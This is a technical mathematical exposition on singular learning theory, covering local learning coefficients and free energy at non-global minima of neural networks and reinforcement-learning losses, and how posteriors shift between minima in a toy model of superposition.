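If the prior is uniform on the interval from −1 to 3, the terms after n L_n(0) add up to about 4.1. For the circle model, with the same P, the noise term alone was about −95. The coefficient is 1/4 in both models, but it determines the logarithmic term of the free energy only in the model on the line.

### The baseline and the remainder

The formula uses the training loss at w*, which we do not know in practice. Training finds a parameter ŵ with a low training loss. Under the variance condition, we can use the lowest training loss in B instead. If ξ_n is positive, the minimum of t − √t ξ_n is −ξ_n²/4, at √t = ξ_n/2. So n L_n(ŵ) is below n L_n(w*) by at most M²/4. Because this difference stays bounded, the coefficient of log n remains λ(w*). In the circle example, the same replacement changed this coefficient from 1/4 to 1/3.

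The bounded difference can still be large. Watanabe notes that its average is d/2 for a regular model that can represent the truth, and much larger for a singular one, where it comes from the maximum of a Gaussian process. At realistic sample sizes the difference may exceed λ log n.

The remainder also depends on the multiplicity m. In the 2024 version of their paper, Lau and colleagues give the full formula in an appendix. In the main text they omit the log log n term and write the remainder as o_p(log log n), meaning it becomes negligible relative to log log n. This is right only if m = 1. If m = 2, for example, the omitted term is −log log n, which is not o_p(log log n). Elliott and colleagues write the remainder as o_p(log n) in their main text, which is right for every m.

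The missing term noticeably affects estimates of λ. For the gap u₁²u₂² on the unit square, without noise, dividing −log I_n by log n at a million samples gives 0.36, although λ is 0.5. For the gap u₁², which has λ = 0.5 and m = 1, the same calculation gives 0.51.

### Losses other than the log likelihood

Elliott and colleagues prove a similar theorem for reinforcement learning in the November 2026 revision of their paper. A policy with parameter w produces a complete episode, or trajectory, τ with probability ρ_w(τ). The regret r(τ) of a trajectory is the best expected return from its starting state minus the return that the agent actually received. The loss is the expected regret,

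R(w) = Σ ρ_w(τ) r(τ).

Agents often learn from episodes that earlier versions of their policy produced. If trajectory τ_i came from the policy with parameter w_i, the estimate of the expected regret is

R_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [ρ_w(τ_i)/ρ_{w_i}(τ_i)] r(τ_i).

The ratio of probabilities gives more weight to trajectories that are more likely under w than under w_i, so the average of R_n(w) is R(w). The posterior uses R_n in place of the training loss. The terms of R_n are independent but not identically distributed, so Elliott and colleagues use Lyapunov's central limit theorem, which doesn't require identical distributions.

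Their local variance condition requires a constant C such that, for every w near w* and every policy w′ in a compact set that contains all the w_i,

E_{w′}[((ρ_w(τ) − ρ_{w*}(τ)) r(τ)/ρ_{w′}(τ))²] ≤ C (R(w) − R(w*)).

The quantity inside the square is one trajectory's contribution to R_n(w) − R_n(w*), so it corresponds to f. The condition again bounds its second moment by a multiple of its mean.

A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose an agent takes one action, and near a local minimum at θ = 0 it chooses among three actions with these probabilities:

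| Regret of the action | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 + θ − θ⁴ |
| 1 | 1/2 − 2θ + θ⁴ |
| 2 | 1/4 + θ |

The expected regret is 1 + θ⁴. For small positive θ, the agent trades a certain regret of 1 for an even gamble between 0 and 2, which changes its behaviour but hardly changes its expected regret. If the data come from the policy at θ = 0, the second moment is about 24θ², while the gap in expected regret from θ = 0 is θ⁴, so no constant C keeps the second moment below C times the gap as θ approaches 0.

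An optimal policy cannot make such a trade when no trajectory has negative regret, because all its probability is already on trajectories with zero regret. Moving probability to a trajectory with positive regret raises the expected regret in proportion to the probability moved. Elliott and colleagues use this to show that every global minimum satisfies the condition if the regrets and the probability ratios are bounded. They write that we have to verify the condition at a degenerate non-global minimum.

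Under the condition, the division argument gives the contribution of each trajectory a factor u^k. For a small neighbourhood U of w* and inverse temperature β, their theorem then gives

∫_U φ(w) exp(−nβ R_n(w)) dw = exp(−nβ R_n(w*)) (C_β n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) + smaller terms).

C_β is an ordinary constant at a global minimum but a positive random variable at a non-global one. This is because, near an optimal policy, the contributions of the trajectories are never negative and average to u^(2k). Almost every contribution must therefore have the full factor u^(2k), not just u^k, so the noise is of order t/√n and disappears as n grows. At a non-global minimum, contributions of opposite sign can partly cancel, so the noise may be of order √t and remain in the limit.

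The theorem describes C_β as a random variable that does not depend on n. We should read this as a statement about the distribution of C_β, because the noise ξ_n keeps changing as new data arrive and only its distribution converges. A corollary in the same paper states the result in these terms, saying that the free energy minus its leading terms converges in distribution.

For log likelihoods, the constant is usually random even at a global minimum. When w* reproduces the true distribution, ξ has variance 2 at w*, so the noise of order √t remains.

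The theorem also rests on several standing assumptions:

- The parameter set is compact, and the rewards, transition probabilities and policies are analytic.
- The estimate R_n is analytic in w and in the policies that produced the data, with finite moments of some even order above 2. This is automatic if there are finitely many possible trajectories. At a non-global minimum, the divided contributions must have the same property for the noise to converge.
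- The policies w_i converge to a policy in the interior of the parameter set that is not optimal. An optimal policy may give some trajectories probability zero, and the estimate would then divide by zero.
- The model contains an optimal policy, and no trajectory that the agent can produce has negative regret. This second part can fail if the environment is random, because a lucky episode may earn more than the best expected return. It holds in deterministic environments.

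The theorem assumes nonnegative regret even when w* is not a global minimum, although the division argument for such minima does not use this assumption. In Elliott and colleagues' grid experiment, the moves are deterministic and there are finitely many trajectories. But their network uses ReLU units, which are not analytic, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it.

Ordinary log loss needs separate treatment because the theorem requires ρ_w to be a probability distribution, while in the general setup −log p(x|w) takes the place of ρ_w and can be negative. Elliott and colleagues refer to Watanabe's results for this case. The free energy formula for a classifier or regression network at a non-global minimum therefore depends on Watanabe's theorem applied to the ball B.

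### What the posterior near w* predicts

The local coefficient also tells us how well the parameters near w* predict new data. Confine the posterior to B at β = 1 and average the densities p(x|w) over it. Let G_n(B) be the expected loss of this forecast on a new observation. Its average over samples is again the average increase in free energy when the sample grows by one:

E[G_n(B)] = E[F_{n+1}(B)] − E[F_n(B)].

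Watanabe states this identity for whole models, and it holds for any fixed region. The term n L_n(w*) adds L(w*) to the difference, and λ log n adds about λ/n. This suggests

E[G_n(B)] = L(w*) + λ(w*)/n + o(1/n).

Subtracting the two expansions doesn't prove this, because a bounded remainder could itself change by an amount of order 1/n from one sample size to the next. Watanabe proves the law in 2010 by working directly with the standard form. For a general inverse temperature β, he obtains

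E[G_n(B)] = L(w*) + ((λ − ν)/β + ν)/n + o(1/n),

when we apply his result to the restricted model. Here ν is the singular fluctuation. It is β/2 times the limiting expected value of a sum over the sample, whose terms are the posterior variances of log p(X_i|w). In the proof, λ comes from an integration by parts over t, and ν from one over the Gaussian process ξ. At β = 1, ν cancels.

The normal model with variance one and unknown mean a, fitted to data with mean zero and variance 4, shows the cancellation explicitly. With a flat prior, the posterior for a is normal around the sample mean with variance 1/n. The forecast is then normal with variance 1 + 1/n, and its expected loss is

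L(w*) + ½ log(1 + 1/n) ≈ L(w*) + 1/(2n).

This agrees with λ = 1/2, even though the sample mean has four times the variance the model assumes, because the extra width of the forecast compensates for the error in its center. If we draw a single parameter from the posterior, its expected loss is L(w*) + 5/(2n). This matches Watanabe's formula for a single draw at β = 1, L(w*) + (λ + ν)/n, with ν = 2.

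For the posterior confined near the short bump, the expected loss is L(w*) + 1/n to leading order. With 1,000 samples, uncertainty about that bump's exact height and position adds about 0.001 to the expected loss. L(w*) already includes the loss from missing the tall bump, and more data from the same true distribution do not reduce that loss as long as the parameters stay in B.

The law fails along with the free energy formula. In the circle example, the learning coefficient predicts an expected loss 1/(4n) above L(w*). With the noise term −0.945 |ξ|^(4/3) n^(1/3) in the free energy, the expected loss is instead about 0.26 n^(−2/3) below L(w*). For a million samples, this decrease is about 0.000026, roughly a hundred times the predicted increase.

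## Which non-global minima of neural networks meet the condition

The circle model is artificial. In a neural network, whether a non-global minimum meets the condition depends on how the network's remaining errors relate to the way its output changes at nearby parameters.

### The loss gap of a network

Let h_w(s) be the output of the network with parameter w at input s. In regression this is the prediction. In classification it is the vector of logits, the scores that the softmax function turns into class probabilities. In both cases, the loss on one example (s, y) is

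−log p(y|s, w) = ψ(h_w(s)) − h_w(s) · y + a term without w.

For regression with noise of variance one, ψ(h) = ½|h|². For classification, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0s for the others, and ψ(h) = log Σ exp(h_k). The gradient of ψ is the mean of y under the model, which is the prediction itself in regression and the vector of class probabilities in classification.

Let g(s) be the true mean of y at input s, let e(s) be the model's mean at w* minus g(s), and let Δ(s) = h_w(s) − h_w*(s) be the change in output. The loss gap is the average of ψ(h_w) − ψ(h_w*) − Δ · g. If we replace g by the model's mean at w*, the same average gives the divergence between the two models. Therefore

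L(w) − L(w*) = D(p(·|w*)‖p(·|w)) + E[e(s) · Δ(s)].

This extends the earlier regression formula to classification. We call the second term the misfit term.

By the earlier test, the variance condition holds for regression with bounded outputs and errors exactly when at least a fixed fraction of the divergence remains after accounting for the misfit term. The same is true for classification with two classes and bounded logits, because changing the logit then changes the log probability of either class roughly in proportion. With more than two classes, this requirement is still sufficient for the variance condition, but it can be stricter than necessary if some classes never occur.

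### Tests with second derivatives

For regression with one output, the Hessian H of L at w* and the matrix G = E[∇log p ∇log pᵀ] from the regular case are

H = E[∇h ∇hᵀ] + E[e ∇²h],

G = E[(1 + e²) ∇h ∇hᵀ].

The error e can add curvature to H or remove it, but it can only increase G.

The condition requires that Gv = 0 for every direction v with Hv = 0. Along w* + tv, the gap is at most of order t³, while the second moment of the log density ratio is t² vᵀGv plus smaller terms. If vᵀGv were positive, the ratio of the gap to the second moment would go to zero with t. So vᵀGv must be zero, and since G has no negative eigenvalues, Gv = 0. In regression, a direction in which the loss is flat to second order must therefore leave the output unchanged to first order. The model with its truth at the centre of curvature does not meet this requirement.

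A minimum fails the condition only by coincidence, because the misfit has to cancel the curvature from ∇h ∇hᵀ exactly. A small change in the truth usually breaks this cancellation. Flat directions from redundant weights do not depend on cancellation, and they meet the condition because the function does not change along them.

A minimum can pass the test without meeting the condition. Suppose a model has outputs (u², u⁴) and the true outputs are (0, ½). At u = 0, both H and G are zero, but the gap is ½u⁸ and the second moment is about u⁴, so the condition fails.

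A positive definite H guarantees the condition, as shown earlier, but networks with redundant weights rarely have one. A more useful test allows flat directions. Suppose that

- the minima near w* form a smooth surface of dimension k,
- every parameter on the surface gives the same distribution, and
- H has rank d − k, so the loss curves upward in every direction across the surface.

Then the condition holds in a small ball around w*. In coordinates a across the surface and b along it, the gap is at least a constant times |a|². The log density ratio is zero when a = 0, so it grows at most in proportion to |a|, and its second moment is at most a constant times |a|². The coefficient is (d − k)/2, half the rank of H, and the multiplicity is 1.

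The second requirement is easy to overlook, but the other two are not enough without it. The earlier model whose mean can be any point on a circle around the truth meets those two, with k = d = 1, and still fails the condition.

### Splitting a hidden unit

In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) gave what they describe as the first formal proof that such networks have local minima. The minima they found come from smaller networks and satisfy this last test.

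Take a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and one linear output, at a local minimum where its Hessian is positive definite. Choose a hidden unit with input weights u and output weight ζ. Replace it by two units that both have input weights u, with output weights λζ and (1 − λ)ζ. The function is the same for every real number λ, so these parameters form a line in the larger network. The gradient of the larger network's loss is zero everywhere on this line. What happens around it depends on the matrix

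A = ζ E[e(s) φ″(u · s) s sᵀ],

where φ is tanh and s includes a constant 1 if the unit has a bias. Fukumizu and Amari prove the following:

- If A is positive definite, the points with 0 < λ < 1 are local minima and the other points on the line are saddles.
- If A is negative definite, the points with λ < 0 or λ > 1 are local minima and the others are saddles.
- If A has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle.

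The theorem is for the training loss, which is a sum over examples instead of the average E. The proof uses only derivatives of the loss, so it works for the population loss too. It also covers two-class cross-entropy, where e is again the model's mean minus the true mean.

None of these local minima is global, because the saddles on the line have the same loss as the minima, and there are parameters with lower loss right next to the saddles.

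Now take two tanh units with one input and no biases, so that d = 4 and the output is v₁ tanh(w₁s) + v₂ tanh(w₂s). Their proof uses coordinates that separate the flat direction from the others. A slightly simpler version is

v = v₁ + v₂, λ = v₁/v, b = λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂, δ = w₁ − w₂.

Expanding the output in δ gives

h = v tanh(bs) + ½λ(1 − λ) v δ² s² tanh″(bs) + terms of order δ³.

There is no term of order δ because b is the weighted average of w₁ and w₂. Pulling the two input weights apart therefore changes the function only at second order, and the misfit term turns this change into curvature. With x = (v − ζ, b − u), the loss gap is

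L(w) − L(w*) ≈ ½ xᵀH₁x + ½λ(1 − λ)A δ²,

where H₁ is the Hessian of the one-unit network and A = ζ E[e(s) s² tanh″(us)] is now a single number.

If A is positive and λ is between 0 and 1, the loss curves upward in three directions. Neither the loss nor the function changes in the fourth direction, λ. The test for smooth surfaces applies with k = 1, so the condition holds and the coefficient is 3/2. If A is negative, the same is true when λ is less than 0 or greater than 1. With one input and no biases, the line contains local minima whenever A is not zero.

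In larger networks, the minima in the theorem also have positive curvature in every direction except along the line. They all satisfy the condition, with coefficient (d − 1)/2.

Fukumizu and Amari checked the theorem numerically with logistic units. The target was a function that two units can represent, plus slight noise. A single unit fitted to 100 examples had ζ = 0.984 and u = 0.475, and the sum that replaces A was 1.91. At λ = ½, pulling the input weights apart by δ therefore raises the total error by about 0.24δ². The error was higher at all of the million random parameters they tested very close to this point.

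The construction does not produce local minima in networks with several outputs. The output weights of each copy then form a vector, and the network computes the same function as long as the sum of the two vectors is unchanged, even if they point in different directions. The loss has a nonzero gradient at most of these choices of vectors, including some arbitrarily close to the line, so every point on the line is a saddle. Fukumizu and Amari leave open whether such networks have other local minima.

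### The same weights with a different truth

Suppose now that the true function is ζ tanh(us), the function the two units already compute. The error e is zero everywhere, so A = 0 and the misfit term disappears. The gap is half the mean square of

(v − ζ) tanh(us) + (b − u) ζ s tanh′(us) + ½λ(1 − λ) ζ δ² s² tanh″(us)

plus smaller terms. If the inputs take enough different values, these three functions of s are linearly independent. The gap then lies between constant multiples of

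(v − ζ)² + (b − u)² + δ⁴.

The exponents add up to ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4, which equals one of Kurumadani's upper bounds for networks with one input and a single redundant hidden unit.

So the same four weights, computing the same function, have coefficient 3/2 under one true distribution and 5/4 under another. With a million samples, this difference changes the penalty λ log n in the free energy by about 3.5. The coefficient therefore depends on the true distribution as well as the weights. Misfit can also lower the coefficient, as it did in the model with outputs (w, w²).

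Misfit affects the two models differently because it acts on different kinds of directions. In the model with outputs (w, w²), it removes curvature from a direction that changes the output at first order, and the sampling noise in that direction remains. In the split network, it adds curvature to a direction that hardly changes the output. The log density ratio along this direction is of order δ², so its second moment is of order δ⁴, much smaller than the gap.

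This also affects predictions. For a regular truth, Watanabe gives the singular fluctuation ν as half the trace of GH⁻¹. Splitting the unit adds ½ to λ. It adds nothing to ν, because δ has almost no effect on the log probability of individual examples. The one-unit network's Bayesian forecast has expected loss L(w*) + 1/n to leading order. When the posterior is confined near a point inside the segment, the expected loss is L(w*) + 3/(2n), although w* represents the same function.

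Even a small misfit changes the coefficient, but the change matters only in a large enough sample. Let k(s) be the part of s² tanh″(us) that is uncorrelated with tanh(us) and s tanh′(us), which small changes in ζ and u cannot reproduce. If the true function is ζ tanh(us) − κk(s), with ζ and κ positive and κ small, the one-unit network still has a minimum at (ζ, u). Its error there is e = κk, which makes A positive.

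Let R = κ²E[k²] be the mean squared error at this minimum. Once v and b have adjusted, the terms in δ² and δ⁴ are equal when each is about 2R. Below that level, the volume follows the exponent 3/2, and well above it the exponent is close to 5/4. The free energy depends on gaps near 1/n, so the exponent 3/2 matters only when n is much larger than 1/(2R). That means far more than 50 samples for R = 0.01 and far more than 500,000 for R = 10⁻⁶.

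### The ends of the segment

At λ = 0 one of the two units has output weight zero, and at λ = 1 the other one does. Suppose A is positive. If λ is slightly below 0 or slightly above 1, then λ(1 − λ) is negative and moving the two units' input weights apart lowers the loss. Every ball around either endpoint therefore contains parameters with lower loss, so the endpoints are saddles. The volume exponent is 0 at the endpoints and 3/2 at every point between them, although the function and the loss are the same at all these points.

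A ball around an interior point must leave out the ends, so it must be smaller when the point is near an end. The curvature λ(1 − λ)A also goes to zero toward the ends, and at λ = 0.01 it is about 25 times smaller than at the midpoint. The coefficient does not change, but the constant in the volume law grows like 1/√(λ(1 − λ)).

If the prior is flat and the sample is large, a posterior confined to a narrow tube around the segment has this same density in λ. About 41% of its mass lies in the outer fifth of the segment, where λ is below 0.1 or above 0.9. The integral of the density over the segment is finite, so the ends do not add another logarithm to the free energy of the tube.

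If the smaller network is the true model, the ends are ordinary global minima. Near λ = 0 the gap then behaves like (v − ζ)² + (b − u)² + λ²δ⁴, so the local learning coefficient is again 5/4.

Fukumizu and Amari use the ends of the flat segment to explain plateaus in training. If training uses one example at a time, its randomness moves the weights back and forth along the segment until they reach an end, where the loss can fall. In their test, a network with two inputs and three tanh units started close to such a minimum. Its error decreased very slowly for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped suddenly.

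### Where non-global minima occur

Linear networks, which have no activation functions, show that several layers of weights do not by themselves create non-global minima. Take a linear network with one output, squared loss, and any number of layers of any width. Assume that the weights are unrestricted and the data have finite second moments. For input s, the output is Ms, where the row vector M is the product of all the weight matrices. Let R now be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. The loss is convex in M, so if R = 0, the network is at a global minimum.

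We can show by induction on the number of layers that R = 0 at every local minimum. With one layer, the weights are M itself and the claim is immediate. With more layers, we write M = cW, where W is the first weight matrix and c is the product of the others.

1. If we hold W fixed, the remaining layers form a shallower linear network with inputs Ws, also at a local minimum. By induction its gradient RWᵀ is zero.
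2. If c is not zero, the gradient with respect to W is cᵀR. It must be zero, so R = 0.
3. If c = 0 but R is not zero, change the later layers slightly so that c becomes small but nonzero, and add −ηcᵀR/|c| to W for a small η > 0. Then M becomes cW − η|c|R. The first part has no first-order effect on the loss because RWᵀ = 0. The second part lowers the loss by η|c||R|², and the remaining terms are of order |c|². When |c| is much smaller than η the loss falls, so the point was not a local minimum.

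A similar argument works for several outputs if there is one hidden layer at least as wide as the output. This limits what we can learn from linear benchmarks about estimates at non-global minima.

With nonlinear units, non-global minima occur even when the network can represent the true function. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no biases and Gaussian inputs. The true function is such a network, called the teacher, and the network being trained is called the student. Their teacher has two inputs and three hidden units of equal strength, whose weight vectors point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. They prove that every student with three or more hidden units has a non-global minimum with positive output weights.

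At width three, the loss is provably strongly convex in a small box around the minimum, using the strength and angle of each unit as the six coordinates. The Hessian is therefore positive definite, so the condition holds and the coefficient is 3. The coefficient is still 3 in the original nine weights, because scaling a unit's input weights up and its output weight down by the same factor does not change the function.

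For wider students, Zimmermann and colleagues split the third unit into several units with the same angle. The point remains a local minimum because a second derivative, which plays the role of A, is positive. Each additional unit adds one angle, which raises the loss quadratically when it changes, and one flat direction, along which strength shifts among the copies. The test for smooth surfaces applies again, since it requires only two derivatives of the loss, and the coefficient at width n is (n + 3)/2. The coefficient therefore rises from 3 at width three to 6.5 at width ten, although the network computes the same function with the same loss.

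Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, with two inputs and a teacher of m units, the units of a student with positive output weights point in at most 2m different directions wherever the gradient is zero. If such a student has more than 2m units, at least two of them must therefore point in the same direction at every minimum.

At these non-global minima, the variance condition follows from the second derivatives. The teacher makes the truth realizable, but realizability guarantees the condition only at global minima.

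Extra width removes some non-global minima. Zimmermann and colleagues recount that Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir found such minima in 2018 for teacher networks with at least six orthonormal units. They add that later work showed that widening the student network turns some minima of this kind into saddles. Huang and colleagues find that local minima correspond to points that attract stochastic gradient descent when it uses each example only once. In wider networks, training reaches the global minima more easily and ends at non-global ones less often.

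Changing the architecture can remove minima that remain when the network is widened. Zimmermann and colleagues add a learned linear skip connection from input to output. They assume that the teacher's output weights are positive and that its units' weight vectors all lie in one plane. Under these assumptions, if the student is at least as wide as the teacher, every local minimum where the student's output weights are nonnegative fits the teacher exactly.

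The proof uses the identity max(0, t) = ½|t| + ½t, which splits the teacher into an absolute-value part and a linear part. The skip connection can fit the linear part, but without it the same weights have to fit both. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary, but their method relies on a formula for pairs of hidden units that has no counterpart in deeper networks.

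*Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) studies training loss with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It divides the parameter space into regions according to which units are active on which training examples. In its experiments, almost no regions had non-global minima once the width exceeded the number of possible activation patterns for one unit. At smaller widths, the share of regions with such minima reached about 0.1. These are minima of a penalized training loss, so they do not directly show how common non-global minima of the population loss are.

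*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) shows that polynomial networks have non-global minima at any width. The hidden units compute a_i (w_i · s)^k, and at these minima all the input weights w_i are zero and all the output weights a_i are negative. If k is even and the true function is positive, the output near such a point can only be zero or negative, so every change in output makes the fit worse. The misfit term is therefore never negative, so the gap is at least as large as the divergence, and the condition holds for bounded inputs. This argument works even for k = 4, where the test for smooth surfaces does not apply because the Hessian is zero.

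For k = 2, with one unit, one input and true function s², the gap at a = −1 is E[s⁴](w² + ½w⁴). The first term is the misfit term and gives a local learning coefficient of 1/2. If the true function were zero, only the second term would remain, and the coefficient would be 1/4.

*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* also proves that continuous-time gradient descent reaches these minima from a set of starting points with positive volume. The quantity a_i² − |w_i|²/k stays constant during this training. If it starts positive, a_i can never reach zero, so a_i keeps its sign. Therefore, if every a_i starts negative and every one of these quantities starts positive, the network can never produce a positive output.

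## Comparing minima that have different losses

The learning coefficient doesn't measure the loss at the minimum, L(w*), so a minimum with a low coefficient can still have a high loss. The free energy formula includes both, so we can use it to calculate how much extra loss a lower coefficient can offset.

### Subtracting two free energies

Let w₁ and w₂ be local minima with multiplicity 1, inside small balls B₁ and B₂ where the variance condition holds. Suppose w₁ is simpler but has the higher loss, so that the loss gap δ = L(w₁) − L(w₂) and the coefficient gap Δ = λ₂ − λ₁ are both positive. Subtracting the two local free energies gives

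F_n(B₁) − F_n(B₂) = n(L_n(w₁) − L_n(w₂)) + (λ₁ − λ₂) log n + O_p(1).

The exponential of this difference is the posterior mass of B₂ divided by that of B₁. If we replace the training losses by population losses and drop the bounded remainder, the difference becomes nδ − Δ log n. It is zero at the sample size n* that satisfies

n*/log n* = Δ/δ.

The posterior puts more weight on the simpler minimum w₁ when n is below n*, and on w₂ when n is above n*. Elliott and colleagues give the same equation for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss.

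For a loss gap of 0.001 and a coefficient gap of 5, the ratio n*/log n* is 5,000 and n* is about 54,500. (The equation has another solution just above n = 1, where a formula for large samples means nothing.)

Some pairs of minima have no n*. Since n/log n is never below e (about 2.72), the minimum with the lower loss is favored at every sample size if Δ/δ is less than e. For the polynomial P, the coefficient gap is 1/4 and the loss gap is 8/15, so the ratio is about 0.47. The short bump and the tall bump have the same coefficient, so the short bump has no simplicity advantage to offset its higher loss.

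The posterior can put more weight on the simpler minimum even when that minimum gives worse predictions. With the posterior confined to one ball, the expected loss of the forecast is L(w*) + λ/n to leading order. In the example, B₁ gives the better forecast only while 5/n exceeds 0.001, or up to 5,000 samples. Between 5,000 and 54,500 samples, the posterior typically favors B₁ although B₂ predicts new data better. The free energy adds up prediction losses over the whole sample, so B₂'s poor early predictions keep its total higher until its better later predictions offset them.

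Cullen and colleagues limit the preference for low coefficients to minima with comparable training loss. The losses must differ by well below Δ log n/n, where Δ is the gap between the coefficients and n is the number of samples. For a gap of 5, this bound is 0.0085 with 5,000 samples but only 0.00007 with a million.

### What a single data set decides

The calculation of n* used population losses, but the posterior depends on training losses. Because w₁ and w₂ generally give different distributions, their training losses fluctuate differently. If the difference between their losses on one example has standard deviation σ, then n(L_n(w₁) − L_n(w₂)) has standard deviation σ√n. For σ = 0.1, the terms are:

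| Samples n | Mean loss term, 0.001n | Coefficient term, 5 log n | Standard deviation of the loss term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 43 | 7 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 50 | 14 |
| 54,500 | 54 | 54 | 23 |
| 200,000 | 200 | 61 | 45 |

At n* the two competing terms cancel on average, which leaves a random difference with a standard deviation of about 23. So in about 84% of data sets of this size, one of the two balls has more than 99% of their combined posterior mass, but which one it is depends on the sample.

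Averaged over many data sets, the log odds cross zero at n*, but for a single data set they may cross well before or after it. The mean difference is less than two standard deviations from zero for all n between about 21,000 and 131,000. As the data set grows, the difference changes like a random walk with a slow drift, so the posterior may switch back and forth between the minima several times.

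For every data set, the coefficient term multiplies the odds in favor of the simpler minimum by n⁵. For almost every dataset, the odds eventually favor the minimum with the lower loss, because nδ grows faster than both √n and log n. However, we cannot use the population losses and coefficients to predict the sample size at which the odds will switch for a particular data set.

The variance condition can limit this uncertainty. If w₂ is a global minimum and the condition holds on the whole parameter set with constant c, then σ² is at most δ/c. If w₂ also reproduces the true distribution and the two densities are close, c is about 1/2, so σ is about 0.045 and the noise at n* falls from 23 to about 10.

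If neither minimum is global, the local conditions do not constrain σ, because each one compares parameters only within its own ball. The loss gap can therefore be tiny while σ is large. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, n* is about 671,000. At that n, each competing term is about 67, while the noise is about 82. In the extreme case of an exact tie in loss, the noise outweighs any difference in coefficients.

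### After the posterior has moved on

As the number of samples grows, the posterior over the whole parameter set places less and less of its mass near any non-global minimum, and that mass tends to zero. With 200,000 samples, the mass of B₁ in the example is typically about e^(−139) times that of B₂. The coefficient λ₁ still describes a posterior confined to B₁.

A lower coefficient can favor the higher-loss minimum only up to a finite sample size, n*. Doubling the coefficient gap to 10 raises n* from 54,500 to about 117,000, while raising the loss gap to 0.01 instead lowers it to about 4,000. A network with a much higher loss than the best available one would need a far lower coefficient to keep its share of the posterior in a large sample.

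### The posterior in a toy model of superposition

An early test of this tradeoff comes from Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The toy model, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2022, compresses several inputs into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. In the main experiment there are six inputs and two hidden numbers. The reconstruction of an input vector x is

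ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a 2-by-6 matrix and b is a list of six biases, for 18 parameters in all. In each example, a single input, chosen at random, has a value between 0 and 1, and the others are zero.

Each column of W represents one input as an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss has critical points where arrows of equal length point to the corners of a regular polygon. In the 5-gon, the network represents five inputs and ignores the sixth. The 5⁺-gon also represents five inputs, but it always outputs 1/12 for the sixth, which is that input's average value. The 6-gon represents all six inputs.

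| Polygon | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

These coefficients are half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss. At the 5-gon, small changes to the sixth arrow and its bias don't change the loss either, so there are four flat directions and the coefficient is (18 − 4)/2 = 7. At the other two polygons, rotation is the only flat direction, so the coefficient is 17/2.

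Chen and colleagues assume the variance condition without checking it. We can check it for these three polygons if we take them to be local minima. Moving along the flat directions doesn't change the network's output on any possible input, and the loss rises quadratically in all other directions. The earlier test for smooth surfaces therefore applies, and the condition holds near each polygon.

It is less clear what happens at the 4-gons, which have higher losses. The loss there has different second derivatives in different directions, so it is not analytic and the standard theorem does not apply.

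To predict when the posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, Chen and colleagues used the loss gap of 0.02055 and the coefficient gap of 1.5. From these two gaps alone, the predicted switch would be at about 445 samples. They also included a constant of 2.75, because their standard normal prior gives lower density to the longer arrows of the 6-gon. The constant raised the prediction to 601 samples.

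They then sampled from the posterior with a Markov chain method, using ten data sets for each sample size and six chains for each data set. They grouped the results by the number of arrows on the outer boundary and the number of positive biases. The most common polygon changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between sample sizes of 600 and 700.

The agreement is good, but the prediction uses population losses and so ignores sampling noise. The arrow lengths and biases that Chen and colleagues list give a standard deviation of about 0.17 for the loss difference on one example. At 601 samples, the noise is about 4, compared with 12 for the loss term. In a single data set, this can easily move the switch by more than 200 samples in either direction. Averaging over ten data sets reduces the uncertainty to roughly 80 samples, so the experiment could not have confirmed the prediction much more precisely.

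The table and the printed model also scale the loss differently. The table reports mean squared errors, but the model's likelihood is proportional to exp(−½‖x − reconstruction‖²), so its negative logarithm contains only half the squared error. With half the loss gap, the same calculation predicts a switch at about 1,300 samples. The agreement therefore depends on the sampler having used the full squared error, or on constants the prediction leaves out, such as the extent of the flat surface around the 5-gon.

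Chen and colleagues ran the same test with four and five inputs. With four, the 4-gon reconstructs every input exactly, and it dominated the posterior at every sample size. With five, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon as the sample size grew. The 4⁺-gon has a lower loss than the 4-gon but a higher coefficient. It never dominated because the 5-gon did so before the sample size was large enough for the 4⁺-gon's lower loss to outweigh its higher coefficient.

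The results are less reliable outside the middle range of sample sizes. Below about 400 samples, the posterior is so spread out that many parameters do not resemble any known polygon. At 4,000 samples, most of the chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left, although the formula gives that region only about e^(−52) times the mass of the 6-gon. These chains were in effect sampling the posterior confined to one neighbourhood, which is what the local coefficient describes.

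### Gradient descent on the same model

Chen and colleagues also trained the model by stochastic gradient descent, with 1,000 training examples. They started 30 runs near a 4-gon, and 400 more from samples of the posterior for 100 data points. The loss often plateaued and then dropped suddenly, and the plateaus matched the known critical points. The estimated coefficient rose at each drop. For the 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon, the estimates were close to the theoretical values. At some 4-gons they were negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient, but the estimates still put the polygons in the expected order.

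From these runs, Chen and colleagues propose that every such transition in training has a Bayesian antecedent, a sample size at which the posterior shifts between the same two regions. They call this a hypothesis and say that the two kinds of transition need not be related. They could not determine whether two of the training transitions they saw, both between different 4-gons, have antecedents. They also never saw gradient descent move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although this is the clearest transition in the posterior.

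The move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon shows how loose the connection is. Gradient descent made this move with 1,000 training examples. By the free energy formula, the posterior at that sample size still puts about 30 times more weight on the 5-gon than on the 5⁺-gon, and the 5⁺-gon gets more weight only above about 1,600 samples. The move therefore has an antecedent, but at a larger sample size than the one used in training. Gradient descent can move to a minimum with lower loss even when the λ log n penalty gives that minimum less posterior weight.

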